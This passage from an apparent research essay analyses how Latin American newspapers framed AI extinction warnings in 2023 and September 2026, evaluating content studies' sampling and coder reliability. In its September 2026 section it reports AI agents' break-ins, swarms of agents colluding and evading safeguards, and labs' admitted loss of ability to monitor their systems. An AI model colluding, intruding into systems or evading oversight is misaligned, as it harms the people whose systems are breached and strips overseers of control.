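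*The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Sánchez, 2023), published in August, summarises an essay by the critic Evgeny Morozov that appeared in the New York Times on 30 June. Morozov compared AI companies to Uber, which offered cheap rides while investors covered its losses, then raised prices once the investors wanted a return. He expected AI companies to do the same to hospitals and schools that had come to depend on them. He thought this threat was more real than rebel robots, which makes his a distraction reading. Sánchez agreed about the politics but added that people should still watch the existential risks closely.

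The left-leaning monthly Le Monde diplomatique had carried the accusation against Musk in its Southern Cone edition in May. In *Automatización y dependencia*, Massare (2023) reported that AI companies had called the pause letter vague or suspected Musk of a personal interest in delaying their products. Massare did not pursue the point and was more interested in Latin America's dependence on foreign technology, which Luciana Benotti, a computer scientist in Córdoba, compared to exporting grain and importing processed food.

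Cuevas Molina, a Guatemalan professor at the National University of Costa Rica, looked for specific dangers behind the talk of extinction and found mostly speculation. Like Carmona, he was alarmed anyway, largely because corporations devoted to profit controlled AI. His essay, in the magazine Archipiélago, is undated.

| Article | Date | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Cronista (Financial Times) | Around 30 May | Relay | Attributes the claims and quotes no critic of the statement |
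| Primicias | 30 May | Relay | One sceptical sentence, which the writer does not develop |
| Plaza de Armas | 30 May | Relay | Attributes the warning and quotes no critic |
| El País, at IHU | 30 May | Alarm, mild | Opens with the danger, and every source agrees |
| Boyle, at Radiónica | Undated | Relay | Quotes both worried and sceptical experts |
| Sánchez, on Roose | 22 June | Relay, with a doubtful comment | Questions the leaders' sincerity |
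| Bruno and colleagues | 30 June | Hype and distraction | Make both arguments in their own voice |
| Cuevas Molina | Undated | Alarm | Fears AI in corporate hands |
| Sánchez, on Morozov | 24 August | Distraction | The argument is Morozov's |
| El Cronista, list of warnings | May | Relay | Attributes each warning to a named person or group |
| La Nación, column | 7 May | None of the four | Mocks the fear without alleging a commercial motive |
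| Massare | May | Distraction, mild | Turns to jobs, data and dependence |
| Curto News | Late May | Relay, leaning to hype | Calls Altman's tour a seduction campaign |
| Cintra | Late May | None of the four | The host promotes its own event |

Only one of these texts is a full hype reading of the extinction statement, and it appeared in an academic journal a month later. The closest examples in news reports were the sentence in Primicias and the description of Altman's tour in Curto News, both probably written by news agencies. The one column from a mainstream opinion page scoffed at the danger but did not criticize the companies. More hype readings may well have appeared in the June opinion pages of Folha, Clarín and La Nación, the most likely places for them.

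Unlike the distraction pieces of April, the Rio commentary was home-grown, though few newspaper readers would ever open the journal that carried it.

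## How often the press sounded alarmed in the first half of 2023

Two content studies, one Argentine and one Peruvian, covered AI articles from the months when the three warnings appeared, and both found more articles favourable to AI than gloomy ones. But the studies included AI news of every kind, from phone apps to cancer scans. Articles about the pause letter, Hinton or the extinction statement may have been far more alarming than AI coverage as a whole.

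### Argentina: 100 articles

Azzara (2023), in *Encuadres en la cobertura sobre IA en Argentina* ("Frames in the coverage of AI in Argentina"), studied 100 articles, 20 each from Infobae, Clarín, La Nación and the websites of the cable news channels TN and A24. TN belongs to the Clarín group, which therefore supplied 40 of the articles. All 100 were published between 22 February and 17 June 2023, and in June each site listed its 20 among its "most relevant" on AI. Azzara first gave every article a single main theme. In a second count, he allowed several frames per article and marked each frame as positive or negative.

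Almost half of the articles ran in science and technology sections. Many were instructions on which new tools to try, where to get them and how to use them, and Infobae ran the most striking examples. More than half of the articles covered AI in industry, more efficient tools or better ways of working. A24 often linked this subject to local production. TN and La Nación focused more on leisure, with posts for Instagram and Twitter and the reactions of people amazed by what a program had made.

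Of the 100 articles, 23 dealt only with how AI would shape the future of humanity, and 16 of those were bleak. Across the full set, however, Azzara found that the outlets mostly presented the future as promising. All five sites described the effects on work as more good than bad. Few of the articles about AI-made pictures and videos mentioned fakes, although false photographs of Pope Francis and of Donald Trump's arrest had spread worldwide in March.

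Alarm was therefore concentrated in articles about humanity's future. A reader who opened one would probably find it grim, but these grim articles made up only 16% of the set. Someone who read about AI mainly to find useful tools, such as photo editors, might have missed them.

The articles devoted to regulation mostly followed the European Union's attempts to write an AI law. TN and Infobae published the most noticeable ones, and none of Clarín's 20 articles was solely about regulation. Articles that discussed rules were mostly negative about them. Some connected regulation with a loss of freedom, and others criticised how governments were going about it. The signatories of the pause letter had asked governments to step in, but these sites described the danger more often than they gave a sympathetic account of government intervention.

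### Peru: 302 texts

Yucra-Mamani, Aragón-Cruz and Torres-Cruz (2024), at the National University of the Altiplano in Puno, in southern Peru, coded a larger set of 302 texts. *La inteligencia artificial en el entorno mediático* ("Artificial intelligence in the media environment") covers texts that eight outlets published from January to June 2023. The researchers looked at headlines, pictures, captions, body text and sources, and judged whether each text was for AI, against it or neutral. They also gave each text one specific frame, such as benefit, concern, or responsibility and regulation.

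Of the texts, 53% were classed as favourable, 30.8% as against and 16.2% as neutral. The most common specific frame was benefit, with 105 texts (35%), followed by concern, with 78 (26%). Many of the favourable texts were about health. One said drones would deliver insulin, and another reported that AI might find sperm in infertile men ten thousand times faster.

Yucra-Mamani and colleagues report each outlet's results as a share of all 302 texts, which makes the outlets with the most texts look the most opinionated. El País leads in favourable coverage by this measure, with 12.6%, mainly because it supplied the most texts. The results differ when each outlet's counts are divided by its own total.

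| Outlet | Texts | Favourable | Against | Neutral | Framed by concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La República | 55 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 38% |
| Euronews in Spanish | 69 | 39% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| CNN en Español | 57 | 53% | 33% | 14% | 30% |
| El País, América address | 73 | 52% | 29% | 19% | 25% |
| TV Perú | 15 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| El Comercio | 27 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 4% |
| Two outlets in Puno | 6 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
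| All eight | 302 | 53% | 31% | 16% | 26% |

In Lima, 24 of the 55 texts in the left-leaning daily La República were against AI, compared with one of 27 in El Comercio, which is older and more conservative. The contrast is unexpected because Sandoval found that papers in Argentina with opposite politics covered AI in much the same way. Politics may have little to do with the difference, because El Comercio's texts were mostly about benefits or about social and cultural curiosities, and a newsroom that runs its AI stories in the lifestyle pages will sound cheerful whatever its politics.

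Two thirds of the texts came from CNN, Euronews and El País, which are based in the United States, France and Spain. Their coverage reached Peruvians, but it is poor evidence of what Peruvian journalists thought. Of the 103 texts from the five Peruvian outlets, 63% were favourable to AI and 26% were against it. La República published 24 of the 27 negative texts, and the other four outlets published only three among their 48. How alarmed the press seemed to a Peruvian would therefore have depended heavily on whether they read La República.

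Regulation was largely a foreign subject here too. Euronews, which follows the European institutions closely, used the regulation frame in 19 of its 69 texts. The five Peruvian outlets together used it in ten of 103, although Peru's government published a national AI law on 5 July, days after the period ended.

### Chance and selection

Of the 23 articles Azzara studied, 16 (70%) were bleak. With so few articles, chance could have shifted that share considerably. If the 23 were a random sample of everything the five sites had published about humanity's future, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 49% to 84%, and at the low end about half of such articles would have been hopeful.

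The sample was also not random, and no formula can correct for that. News sites rank articles by their own rules and adapt the list to the reader. Azzara used a virtual private network, which hides the user's location and identity, to reduce this effect, but he acknowledges that the same set would be very hard to assemble again. The set would contain too many alarming articles if they attracted more clicks and clicks raised an article's rank, or too few if the ranking favoured practical guides.

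For the same reason, the lack of articles about regulation in Clarín's sample is only weak evidence that the newspaper neglected the subject. If one in ten of its AI articles had been about regulation, a random draw of 20 would still contain none of them about one time in eight.

The Peruvian team used a convenience sample, picking material that suited the study and was within reach. They chose outlets for their reputation, credibility and audience, but do not explain how they chose the texts. The 73 texts from El País are probably a selection, since González-Arias and López-García found 36 AI articles in that newspaper in a single month of the same spring.

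If the texts were a random sample, La República's true share of negative texts would lie between about 31% and 57%, and El Comercio's between 1% and 18%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. El País's range, about 20% to 40%, overlaps with La República's, so the difference between those two could be due to chance. So could the difference between the three international outlets, where 33% of texts were against AI, and the five Peruvian ones, where 26% were.

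### What a reliability of 0.40 means

A random sample would not help if the researchers had sorted the texts inconsistently. The only reliability figure that Yucra-Mamani and colleagues report is 0.40, which they call "moderate". It comes from a split-half test. The analyst divides the items on the coding form into two halves, A and B, gives every text a score on each half, and checks whether texts that score high on one also score high on the other. The statistic, known as lambda 4, is

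λ₄ = 4 × cov(A, B) ÷ var(A + B)

where the covariance measures how far the two scores move together and the variance measures how much the total score differs from text to text. A value of 1 means that the halves move in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If both halves vary equally, 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25 between them. Put another way, about 40% of the variation in total scores would reflect something consistent in the texts, and the other 60% would be noise. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.70. The Peruvian figure is also described as a maximum, so other ways of splitting the form would presumably give the same result or a lower one.

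The categories that the team tested for consistency included genre, sources and the use of photographs or video as well as frames. Low consistency between such different items is unsurprising, since there is no particular reason to expect an article with a video to be more favourable to AI. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that 60% of the texts are in the wrong column. However, readers of the study need to know whether two people, given the same article, would both call it "against", and the researchers report no such comparison.

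Five experts assessed the categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the general frames (favourable or unfavourable) scored 0.72 and the specific ones (concern, regulation or social impact) scored 0.59. The general frames are therefore better supported, though the specific ones matter more to anyone interested in the warnings.

In a Swedish study of English-language news, two trained coders disagreed on about a fifth of the sentences they sorted into three similar groups. If coders disagreed as often on the Peruvian texts, the classification of about 60 of the 302 would be in doubt. That could shift the 30.8% by several points in either direction, but it probably wouldn't erase the gap between La República and El Comercio.

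### Against AI, but for what reason?

The Peruvian team recorded whether a text was for or against AI, but not what its writer thought of the warnings. Even perfect coding would therefore not show whether the press saw the warnings as hype or a distraction. A writer may be enthusiastic about AI and still take extinction seriously, or fiercely criticize AI companies and find the idea absurd.

The team's example headlines show that the category of texts against AI covers a wide range of subjects. One headline is about AI as a weapon of war, another about a faulty robot that had become racist and sexist, and a third about the danger of computer-generated newsreaders spreading disinformation. A fourth revisits Stephen Hawking's "terrifying" prediction of the end of the human race. Hawking died in 2018, so that article counts towards the alarm of 2023 even though its warning was years old.

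The concern frame is just as mixed, covering the possible extinction of humanity, mass job losses in Latin America and the dangers described by the "godfather of AI". A report that Microsoft denied any "existential risk" was classified under responsibility and regulation instead, a category that doesn't show that the company was disputing the warnings.

Four invented articles show what happens when the Peruvian categories meet the four treatments.

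| Invented article | Treatment | Likely label in the Peruvian study |
|---|---|---|
| A columnist writes that AI may soon wipe us out | Alarm | Against, concern |
| A columnist writes that talk of extinction hides racist algorithms | Distraction | Against, concern |
| A columnist writes that AI firms exaggerate the danger to impress investors | Hype | Any of the three |
| A reporter lists who signed the extinction statement | Relay | Against or neutral, concern |

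The first two columnists disagree with each other, but both would be labeled "against AI". A rise in texts with that label could mean that the press had started to believe the extinction statement or to listen to its critics.

Azzara's frames come somewhat closer to measuring alarm, because he separated humanity's future from work and regulation. The 16 articles he classed as bleak are the closest thing to a count of alarm in Argentina. But a neutral agency report of Hinton's fears would count as bleak, and so would an editorial urging readers to panic. None of his four frames (work, leisure, the future and regulation) covers the commercial motives of the people giving the warning, so an article that accused Altman of fearmongering for profit would have been counted under one of those four.

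Neither study breaks its results down by month. The Peruvian texts start in January, almost three months before the pause letter, so the results do not show whether the letter made coverage gloomier.

### What an English-language study adds

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), a study of English-language news, did separate extinction from other dangers. The study collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The second half of that period includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement.

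Software tagged 49,120 sentences about AI with semantic frames. In linguistics, a semantic frame is the type of situation that a word brings to mind, which is different from a journalist's angle on a story. "Warn", for example, brings to mind someone telling someone else about a danger. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, and the warning frame's share tripled. The share of articles containing at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

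Ryazanov and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards caution "and perhaps even alarmism". Caution is the safer conclusion, because when prominent people issue more warnings, a newspaper that merely reports them will print the word "warn" more often. The software cannot distinguish a writer who agrees with the warnings from one who only reports them.

Two of the researchers then read 400 sentences that contained danger-related frames, half from before the launch and half from after. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first comes from the researcher with a background in computer science and the second from the social scientist.

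| What the sentence is about | Before, out of 200 | After, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of danger, all kinds | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Broad or unspecified dangers | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |

Sentences about extinction became more common after the launch, though the increase is only marginally larger than chance could produce in samples this small. Other fears grew faster, so extinction fell from a third of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous to about a quarter. Vague references to "AI risks" roughly doubled. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9% in both halves.

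The coders' agreement is easier to interpret than the Peruvian 0.40. They chose the same broad category (danger, neutral or positive role) for 78.5% of the earlier sentences and 81.5% of the later ones. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.675 to 0.637 even though agreement rose, because most of the later sentences belonged to one category, which makes chance agreement more likely.

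If a quarter of the Peruvian texts that expressed concern were also about extinction, that would be roughly 20 of the 302, or 7%. This is only a guess, because it applies a proportion of English sentences to whole articles in Spanish. But it suggests that the extinction debate may have been a small part of AI news, even at its peak in the spring.

The English results do not contradict the favourable majorities in Argentina and Peru. The coders in Sweden found AI presented as a danger in about two thirds of the later sentences, but they had drawn those sentences from a pool that already mentioned danger, weapons, crime or something similar. Azzara and the Peruvian team counted the recipes and the insulin drones as well. For the ordinary reader, the volume of coverage probably mattered more than any of these percentages. The sites in the English study went from an average of 132 AI articles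 a month to 842, so a reader would have come across many more frightening ones even if the proportion had stayed the same. (The study's abstract calls this a tenfold rise, but those averages give a little over sixfold.)

### The wider research

The two Latin American studies fit the general pattern. In *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies published between 2020 and 2025, including these two. He concludes that coverage is mostly positive and preoccupied with the economy, and that it speculates about the future more than it explains the present. Industry sources often shape its tone. After ChatGPT came out, coverage gave more prominence to ethical and social worries, often in alarmist terms.

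He cites the Peruvian study as an example of a positive or even promotional tone. That is a generous reading of a sample in which nearly a third of the texts were against AI, and it is wrong for La República, where texts for and against were almost equal in number. Summarizing each study in a word or two hides such differences and makes "positive" sound like a consensus.

A comparison in the review may help to explain the Latin American majorities. Ittefaq and colleagues studied newspapers in 12 countries and found more negative coverage in the global north, where it centred on regulation, ethics and jobs, and more positive coverage in the global south, where newspapers presented AI as an answer to problems in areas such as health. The Peruvian stories about surgery and diagnosis fit that description. But according to Sanguinetti's summary, Ittefaq and colleagues explain the difference by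 arguing that Southeast Asian journalism puts collective development first, which may not apply to journalism in Lima or Buenos Aires.

There is little evidence for the region. Of the 55 studies in the review, 23 deal only with English-language media, and 31 include the United States or Britain. Among studies of particular countries, the review lists only one each for Argentina, Brazil and Chile, and the Brazilian one looks at AI as an opportunity for journalism. Sanguinetti searched two large academic databases in English and suggests that searches in other languages might find more. He does not cite Sandoval's Argentine study, for instance.

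### Chile, Mexico and Colombia

The largest count comes from Chile. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier Chilean work to the end of 2023 and to 6,784 items from the same four newspapers. Software sorted the items into 30 topics according to which words tended to occur together. Generative AI took a much larger share in 2023, but the proportions of the other topics hardly changed. The share of articles about machines replacing workers had been falling since 2019, even though the pause letter and half the commentators of 2023 raised that fear.

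The researchers again counted words that signal known problems with AI. Mentions of disinformation rose sharply in 2023 and peaked in July, when the government set up a commission on the subject. The researchers drew their list of eight issues from academic work on the harms of data and algorithms, and it has no category for extinction or loss of control. The count can therefore capture the concerns of people who made the distraction argument, but not the warnings they were arguing against. A Chilean article about human extinction would be counted only if it also mentioned one of the listed issues, such as privacy.

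Valderrama Barragán and colleagues cite French research which found that press criticism of AI took two main forms, fear of robots in a distant future and criticism of biased algorithms in the present. They saw a similar division in Chile, where articles on robots looked ahead and articles on data and algorithms dealt with systems already in use. They did not count how often journalists set the two concerns against each other, as the distraction argument does.

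Chilean newspapers also ran alarming stories that quoted no experts. Reporters asked an image generator to show what the country's cities would look like in 2100 under climate change, then published the pictures under headlines with words such as "devastating". The researchers call this "generative journalism" and object that it treats a program's output as news. Software that counts emotional language would classify these stories as alarmed, although they present climate change as the threat and AI as the source of the prediction.

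The database that supplied the Chilean articles does not mark syndicated content, so the results don't show whether a gloomy passage was written in Chile or abroad. Sandoval had the same problem with a third of his Argentine articles.

Later Chilean research has examined other questions. Humeres, Vega-Poblete and colleagues (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y género en la prensa chilena* ("Artificial intelligence and gender in the Chilean press"), analysed 12,531 news items to study, in terms of gender, whom the press presents as leaders and experts on AI. No comparable count of how often the press sounded alarmed in the first half of 2023 has come to light for Mexico or Colombia.

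Better figures may come from a project, funded by Chile's national research agency, on how newspapers in Chile and Spain have portrayed the risks of AI over time. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, a study of the voices that amplify or play down those risks in the media, lists the project among its sources of support. To settle the question of hype and distraction, the project's researchers would have to start from articles about the warnings themselves and record separately who was speaking, whether the journalist agreed, and which danger was meant.

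## July 2023 to December 2026: how later warnings were reported

In January 2024, seven months after the extinction statement, Folha's news pages were fairly friendly to AI and its opinion pages were hostile. Renato Essenfelder and Ranieri studied that month's printed editions of Folha and O Globo. They collected 134 texts containing the words "inteligência artificial" and dropped those that mentioned it only in passing, which left 52 from each newspaper.

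Of these, 53% were neutral about AI, 25% positive and 22% negative. These are averages across two newspapers that differed widely. Some figures in the table were calculated by subtraction from the researchers' figures.

| Texts | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folha, news | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| Folha, opinion | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| O Globo, news | 17% | 80% | 3% |
| O Globo, opinion | 9% | 82% | 9% |

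Some of these percentages describe very few articles. A quarter of the 104 texts, or 26, were positive, and at most nine of those came from O Globo. Folha therefore published at least 17, all in its news pages. If those were 43% of its news texts, it had about 40 news texts or more, which leaves at most a dozen opinion pieces. The 60% of opinion pieces that were hostile would then be about seven articles or fewer.

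The paper's figures are also inconsistent. News makes up 62.5% of the sample in the results section but 80% in the discussion, and the higher figure fits Folha better. The neutral share is 53% in the results and 55% in the discussion, probably because the number of neutral texts, 55, was reported as a percentage.

Essenfelder and Ranieri compared articles by subject but did not count warnings. Articles on the economy mostly linked AI with efficiency and opportunity. No article on politics was positive and 13 were negative, compared with four negative ones on the economy. The political articles focused on disinformation, manipulation and the lack of rules. Common subjects included elections, digital crime, the job market and film dubbing, but the researchers do not mention extinction. Folha's hostile columnists are therefore poor evidence that the newspaper took the 2023 warnings seriously.

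The most common sources were second-hand, quoted from another outlet instead of interviewed by the writer. People in business came next. Most texts had only one or two sources, and seven had none. The Argentine outlets had relied heavily on other people's reporting before the pause letter, and Hinton's words had reached Córdoba the same way.

### Risk in the other Brazilian studies

A larger study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Spotlight* by Fernandez, Pontes and colleagues, also found that practical subjects were the most prominent in the coverage. The researchers collected 12,308 articles published between 2016 and 2024 by Folha, CNN Brasil and the news sites G1 and Metrópoles. They removed those that only touched on AI, which left 2,557. A program represented each article's meaning as a string of numbers, grouped articles with similar numbers, and picked out the words that set each group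 apart. The researchers then named the groups.

| Outlet | Topics |
|---|---|
| Folha | Changes in work, the future of health |
| CNN Brasil | The technology market, smart devices |
| G1 | Politics and AI, regulation |
| Metrópoles | Digital manipulation, chatbots |

None of the eight is about extinction or loss of control. "Risk" is among the most frequent words in the whole set, along with "security" and "government", and the researchers take this as a sign of concern about ethics and regulation. A word count cannot support much more than that, because "risk" could as easily come from an article about bank fraud.

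Fernandez and colleagues selected the topics that differed most from one outlet to the next, which may also have left out coverage of the warnings. If all four outlets had printed the same agency reports about Hinton or the extinction statement, this method could have excluded that topic.

When the Brazilian government presented its AI plan in July 2024, the dangers O Globo reported were economic. *"IA para o bem de todos"?* (Grigoletto, Dela Silva and Gallo, 2025) examines two of the newspaper's reports from 30 July, using a French school of discourse analysis that looks for what a text takes for granted. The first report led with 23 billion reais of spending, a supercomputer and a system for the public health service. The second focused on President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who asked, "If this thing is so good, why is it artificial?" He opposed using AI if it put people out of work and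 complained that large technology companies took data without permission.

The passages they quote do not mention extinction. The researchers objected that Brazil could not be technologically sovereign while it depended on American companies, a concern similar to the one Massare raised in Le Monde diplomatique the year before. Two reports about a spending plan cannot show how O Globo treated warnings, but they show which risks a Brazilian president thought worth raising.

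### Hinton's 20%

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. An undated El Cronista article that cites figures for 2024 still introduced him as the "godfather" of AI, a Turing Award winner and the man who left Google to speak freely, without calling him a Nobel laureate.

He had told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that there was a 20% chance of humanity dying out because it had lost control of AI. The writer calls this "alarming" and then lists six threats:

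- massive cyberattacks
- election manipulation
- the design of biological weapons
- lethal autonomous weapons
- extreme social polarisation
- mass unemployment

Nearly all of these are things that people might do with AI, or that would follow from companies using it, but the 20% refers to systems that escape human control. The article never explains how that might happen or how Hinton arrived at the number, so readers could judge it only by whether they trusted him. He had described one route in his 2023 interview with El País, when he said that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal.

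El Cronista quotes only Hinton, so its report is an alarm reading. It includes his more hopeful view that people could still develop an AI "that does not want to eliminate us", but adds that the opportunity is closing fast. Hinton also criticised European rules for leaving out military uses of AI, a specific complaint that a reporter could have put to a European official.

### Ten days in September 2026

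The later articles compared here come from September 2026. They do not cover the October 2025 call to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or the limits on AI that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in November 2026.

On 5 September, before that month's most famous warning, the Brazilian technology site TecMundo published an opinion piece, *A 'revolução da IA' é diferente das anteriores… E não para melhor* ("The 'AI revolution' is different from earlier ones… And not for the better"; Rocha, 2026). Its summary describes the existential risks as real and urges readers to act before it is too late. In 2023 TecMundo's rival Tecmasters had published the most alarmed report on the pause letter, Nakagawa's article on Yudkowsky.

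Three days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic. He was younger than Hinton and had won none of Hinton's prizes, so editors had to tell readers why he mattered. In Argentina, Pérez Colomé's *Era investigador de Anthropic y renunció, preocupado por la IA* (2026) called him a young researcher at the company. In Panama, La Prensa's *Por qué se dice que la IA podría acabar con todos* (2026) called him "one of the geniuses of Anthropic".

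Uruguay's El País, which has no connection with the Spanish newspaper, called him an engineer. Zeballos Báez (2026), in *Podría causar la extinción humana*, reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "playing with our lives". The page is tagged EFE, so some of the text probably came from that Spanish news agency. Pérez Colomé's article in La Nación may also have come from Spain, since he is a technology reporter at the Spanish El País.

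The date of the possible catastrophe changed from one report to the next. La Nación's headline quoted Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us before 2030". Ten days later, a Reuters article in Folha reported a threat "possibly within a decade", which would mean by 2036. According to the web address of an earlier Folha story on Coxon, the companies expect the end of humanity "this decade". Somebody may have mistaken "within the decade" for "within a decade".

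A second figure reported that week was a risk of more than 10%. La Nación attributed it to Coxon's boss and said it referred to human extinction in the coming years. The Brazilian newsweekly Veja attributed it to a leader at Anthropic and described it as the risk of a "catastrophe". Reuters reported that another researcher at the company put the risk of extinction above 10%. All three apparently describe the same estimate, although a catastrophe need not mean extinction, as Bryson had pointed out in AFP's explainer.

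The Veja article was *O medo que OpenAI e Anthropic discutem longe dos holofotes* (Machado da Costa, 2026), "The fear that OpenAI and Anthropic discuss away from the spotlight". The headline implicitly contradicts the view that the warnings were hype, because executives who were afraid in private, with no customers or regulators to impress, would not have been making a sales pitch. But Machado da Costa's summary bases this on one former employee's account of what the executives believed.

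### The agency article in Folha

Agency copy had usually been the calmest form of coverage in 2023. *Os dez dias que fizeram soar o alerta sobre IA* (2026), a Reuters article that Folha de S.Paulo put on its business site on 19 September, is an alarm reading because it begins with the AI laboratories in turmoil "as their own creations threatened to destroy humanity itself" and attributes that claim to nobody. The original English may have been milder, since a translator could easily have turned a feared threat into an actual one.

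The ten days of the title began on 3 September, when OpenAI introduced its Astra model and Brockman welcomed reporters to "the era of AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Moments earlier, the company had admitted that it was becoming less able to control or even monitor its systems. Coxon then resigned. Joe Benton, who had also recently left Anthropic, told Reuters that nobody could supervise the systems at the scale the company was training them. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, wrote that he and others sincerely believed AI could kill everyone.

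Reuters gives one sentence, near the start of its article, to break-ins by AI agents like the one that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. It mentions reports of swarms of agents colluding, getting into computer systems and evading safeguards. These events had already happened, whereas the 2023 warnings were mostly about future machines. They do not prove that a later system could wipe people out, but they are better evidence of that danger than a famous person's signature. The article gives far more space to what researchers said they feared.

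The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then asked for a slowdown in developing ever more capable systems. Outsiders had made a similar request to the laboratories in March 2023, and Altman had criticised its wording.

Folha de S.Paulo added its own box of further reading to the story about extinction, with links to four articles. One reported that employees of Microsoft and OpenAI feared "the greatest theft of work in history". Another reported an OpenAI executive's view that Brazil would be the great test of AI in elections. The third was about benign hackers who had broken into OpenAI, and the last was a column by Thomas Friedman of the New York Times, who thought it was already too late to stop the threat. Editors often choose such links by keyword, so the selection may reflect little editorial judgement.

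### Explaining the fear

Several newsrooms published explainers. The BBC's, *Por que há o temor sobre IA acabar com a humanidade* (McMahon, 2026), asks why people fear that AI will end humanity and whether the risk exists. Correio Braziliense, a daily in the capital, ran it on 15 September under the label "Alerta". Estado de Minas, in Belo Horizonte, printed it the same day with the same headline. A study that counted articles would record two from Brazilian newspapers, although both were the same text by one British reporter.

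The financial site InfoMoney ran a Fortune article, *Mundo está em perigo*, in which Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning had "broken" the internet and suggested that the public was far more receptive to it than to earlier warnings. That seems plausible after three years of ChatGPT, but InfoMoney's readers were getting an American magazine's account of the public mood, and there is no comparable measurement for Brazil here.

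In *A IA pode mesmo exterminar a humanidade?* ("Can AI really exterminate humanity?"), Veja's AI columnist set out to explain why a danger that had always seemed to belong in films was worrying researchers and technology bosses (Leme, 2026). Correio do Povo, a Porto Alegre daily, used a similar headline, *IA pode aniquilar a humanidade?* ("Can AI annihilate humanity?"), and a summary that combined researchers' warnings with doubts about whether governments can regulate the technology. The page is undated but includes a photograph of humanoid robots in Poland from 7 September. Folha illustrated the Reuters article with robots at a protest in Poland for slower AI development on the same day.

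### Hype and distraction, three years on

Writers hostile to the AI companies also asked in their headlines whether AI would kill everyone, but they answered differently. On 17 September, the Argentine site Cenital published *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?* ("Are we all going to die at the hands of AI?"; Muro, 2026). Muro argued that every warning about AI companies destroying humanity is also an advertisement for what their products can do.

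Muro's summary is a more careful version of the accusation that Bruno and colleagues made in Rio de Janeiro in 2023, when they called the industry's funders cynical. Because it describes an effect and makes no claim about anyone's motives, it would hold even if Coxon was entirely sincere, but it also cannot show that he was wrong.

That evening, the Brazilian magazine Revista Opera argued in *A IA nos matará?* (2026) that companies use almost religious language about AI to keep investors' expectations high and to draw attention away from risks that already exist.

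The sceptics' argument is harder to sustain than it was in May 2023 because the executives have now called for a slowdown, which, unlike the extinction statement, would require their companies to give something up if they kept to it. But sceptics can reply that investors were still betting billions despite the crisis of confidence, according to Folha's subheading on the Reuters article. The warnings had evidently not driven investors away, but this does not show that they had attracted them, since investors might have been paying for Astra's abilities and ignoring the warnings.

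Perfil's *Ex investigador de Anthropic alertó sobre el avance de la IA* (2026) is an ordinary news report that includes the accusation. The Argentine newspaper's fuller headline quotes Coxon as saying "We employees are terrified". The summary reports that his forecasts had revived both calls for regulation and criticism of Anthropic for its commercial interests, without endorsing either. None of the four news reports on the extinction statement in 2023 had included such criticism.

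Aragon (2026) gave the purest version of the argument that warnings about AI distract from real dangers. *IA*, his long essay for the Brazilian site Outras Palavras, opened with Coxon's resignation. A campaign against environmental racism reposted it on 15 September. He thought the hypothetical risk of superintelligent machines turning on their makers was hiding the real risk that corporations will acquire enough knowledge to reorganise human relations. Gebru and colleagues had made a similar point about concentrated power in March 2023, though Portuguese readers had to rely on a translation at the time.

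Aragon wanted societies to stop the corporations. Someone terrified of extinction might want the same thing for a different reason. His word "hypothetical" still fits extinction, but since the break-ins it no longer fits every way an AI system might act against its makers' wishes.

The table sorts the September articles by headline and summary, and Folha's also by the opening of the text. An article that quotes several critics further down could belong in another row.

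| Article | Date | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocha | 5 September | Alarm | Calls the existential risks real |
| Pérez Colomé | 9 September | Relay, leaning to alarm | Coxon and his boss agree |
| Zeballos Báez | 9 September | Relay | Attributes the warnings |
| Machado da Costa | 9 September | Relay, leaning to alarm | The headline takes the fear as established |
| La Prensa | 10 September | Relay, leaning to alarm | Calls AI's development unstoppable |
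| Lichtenberg | 11 September | Relay | Explains the public's reaction |
| McMahon | 15 September | Relay | Asks whether the risk exists |
| Perfil | 15 September | Relay | Reports the fear and the commercial criticism |
| Aragon | 15 September | Distraction | Says a hypothetical risk hides a real one |
| Muro | 17 September | Hype | Says warnings promote the companies |
| Revista Opera | 17 September | Hype and distraction | Points to investors and to present risks |
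| Leme | 18 September | Relay | Explains why the alarm spread |
| Folha (Reuters) | 19 September | Alarm | States the threat to humanity as fact |
| Correio do Povo | Undated | Relay | Attributes the warnings to researchers |

Three of the 14 articles dismiss the warning as hype or a distraction, the same proportion as in the comparison set for the extinction statement. Neither set is a random sample, so the match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that such dismissals had become less common as AI advanced. Muro and Revista Opera, writing for a general audience, published theirs nine days after Coxon left, whereas Bruno and colleagues took a month.

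Only two of the articles are clear alarm readings, fewer than for the pause letter. But the relays are more frightening than in 2023 because the warnings they quote are more frightening. A neutral report in 2023 might quote Altman admitting to being "a little afraid", while an equally neutral one in 2026 could have a headline quoting a warning of death before 2030.

### Roque's essay on AI hype

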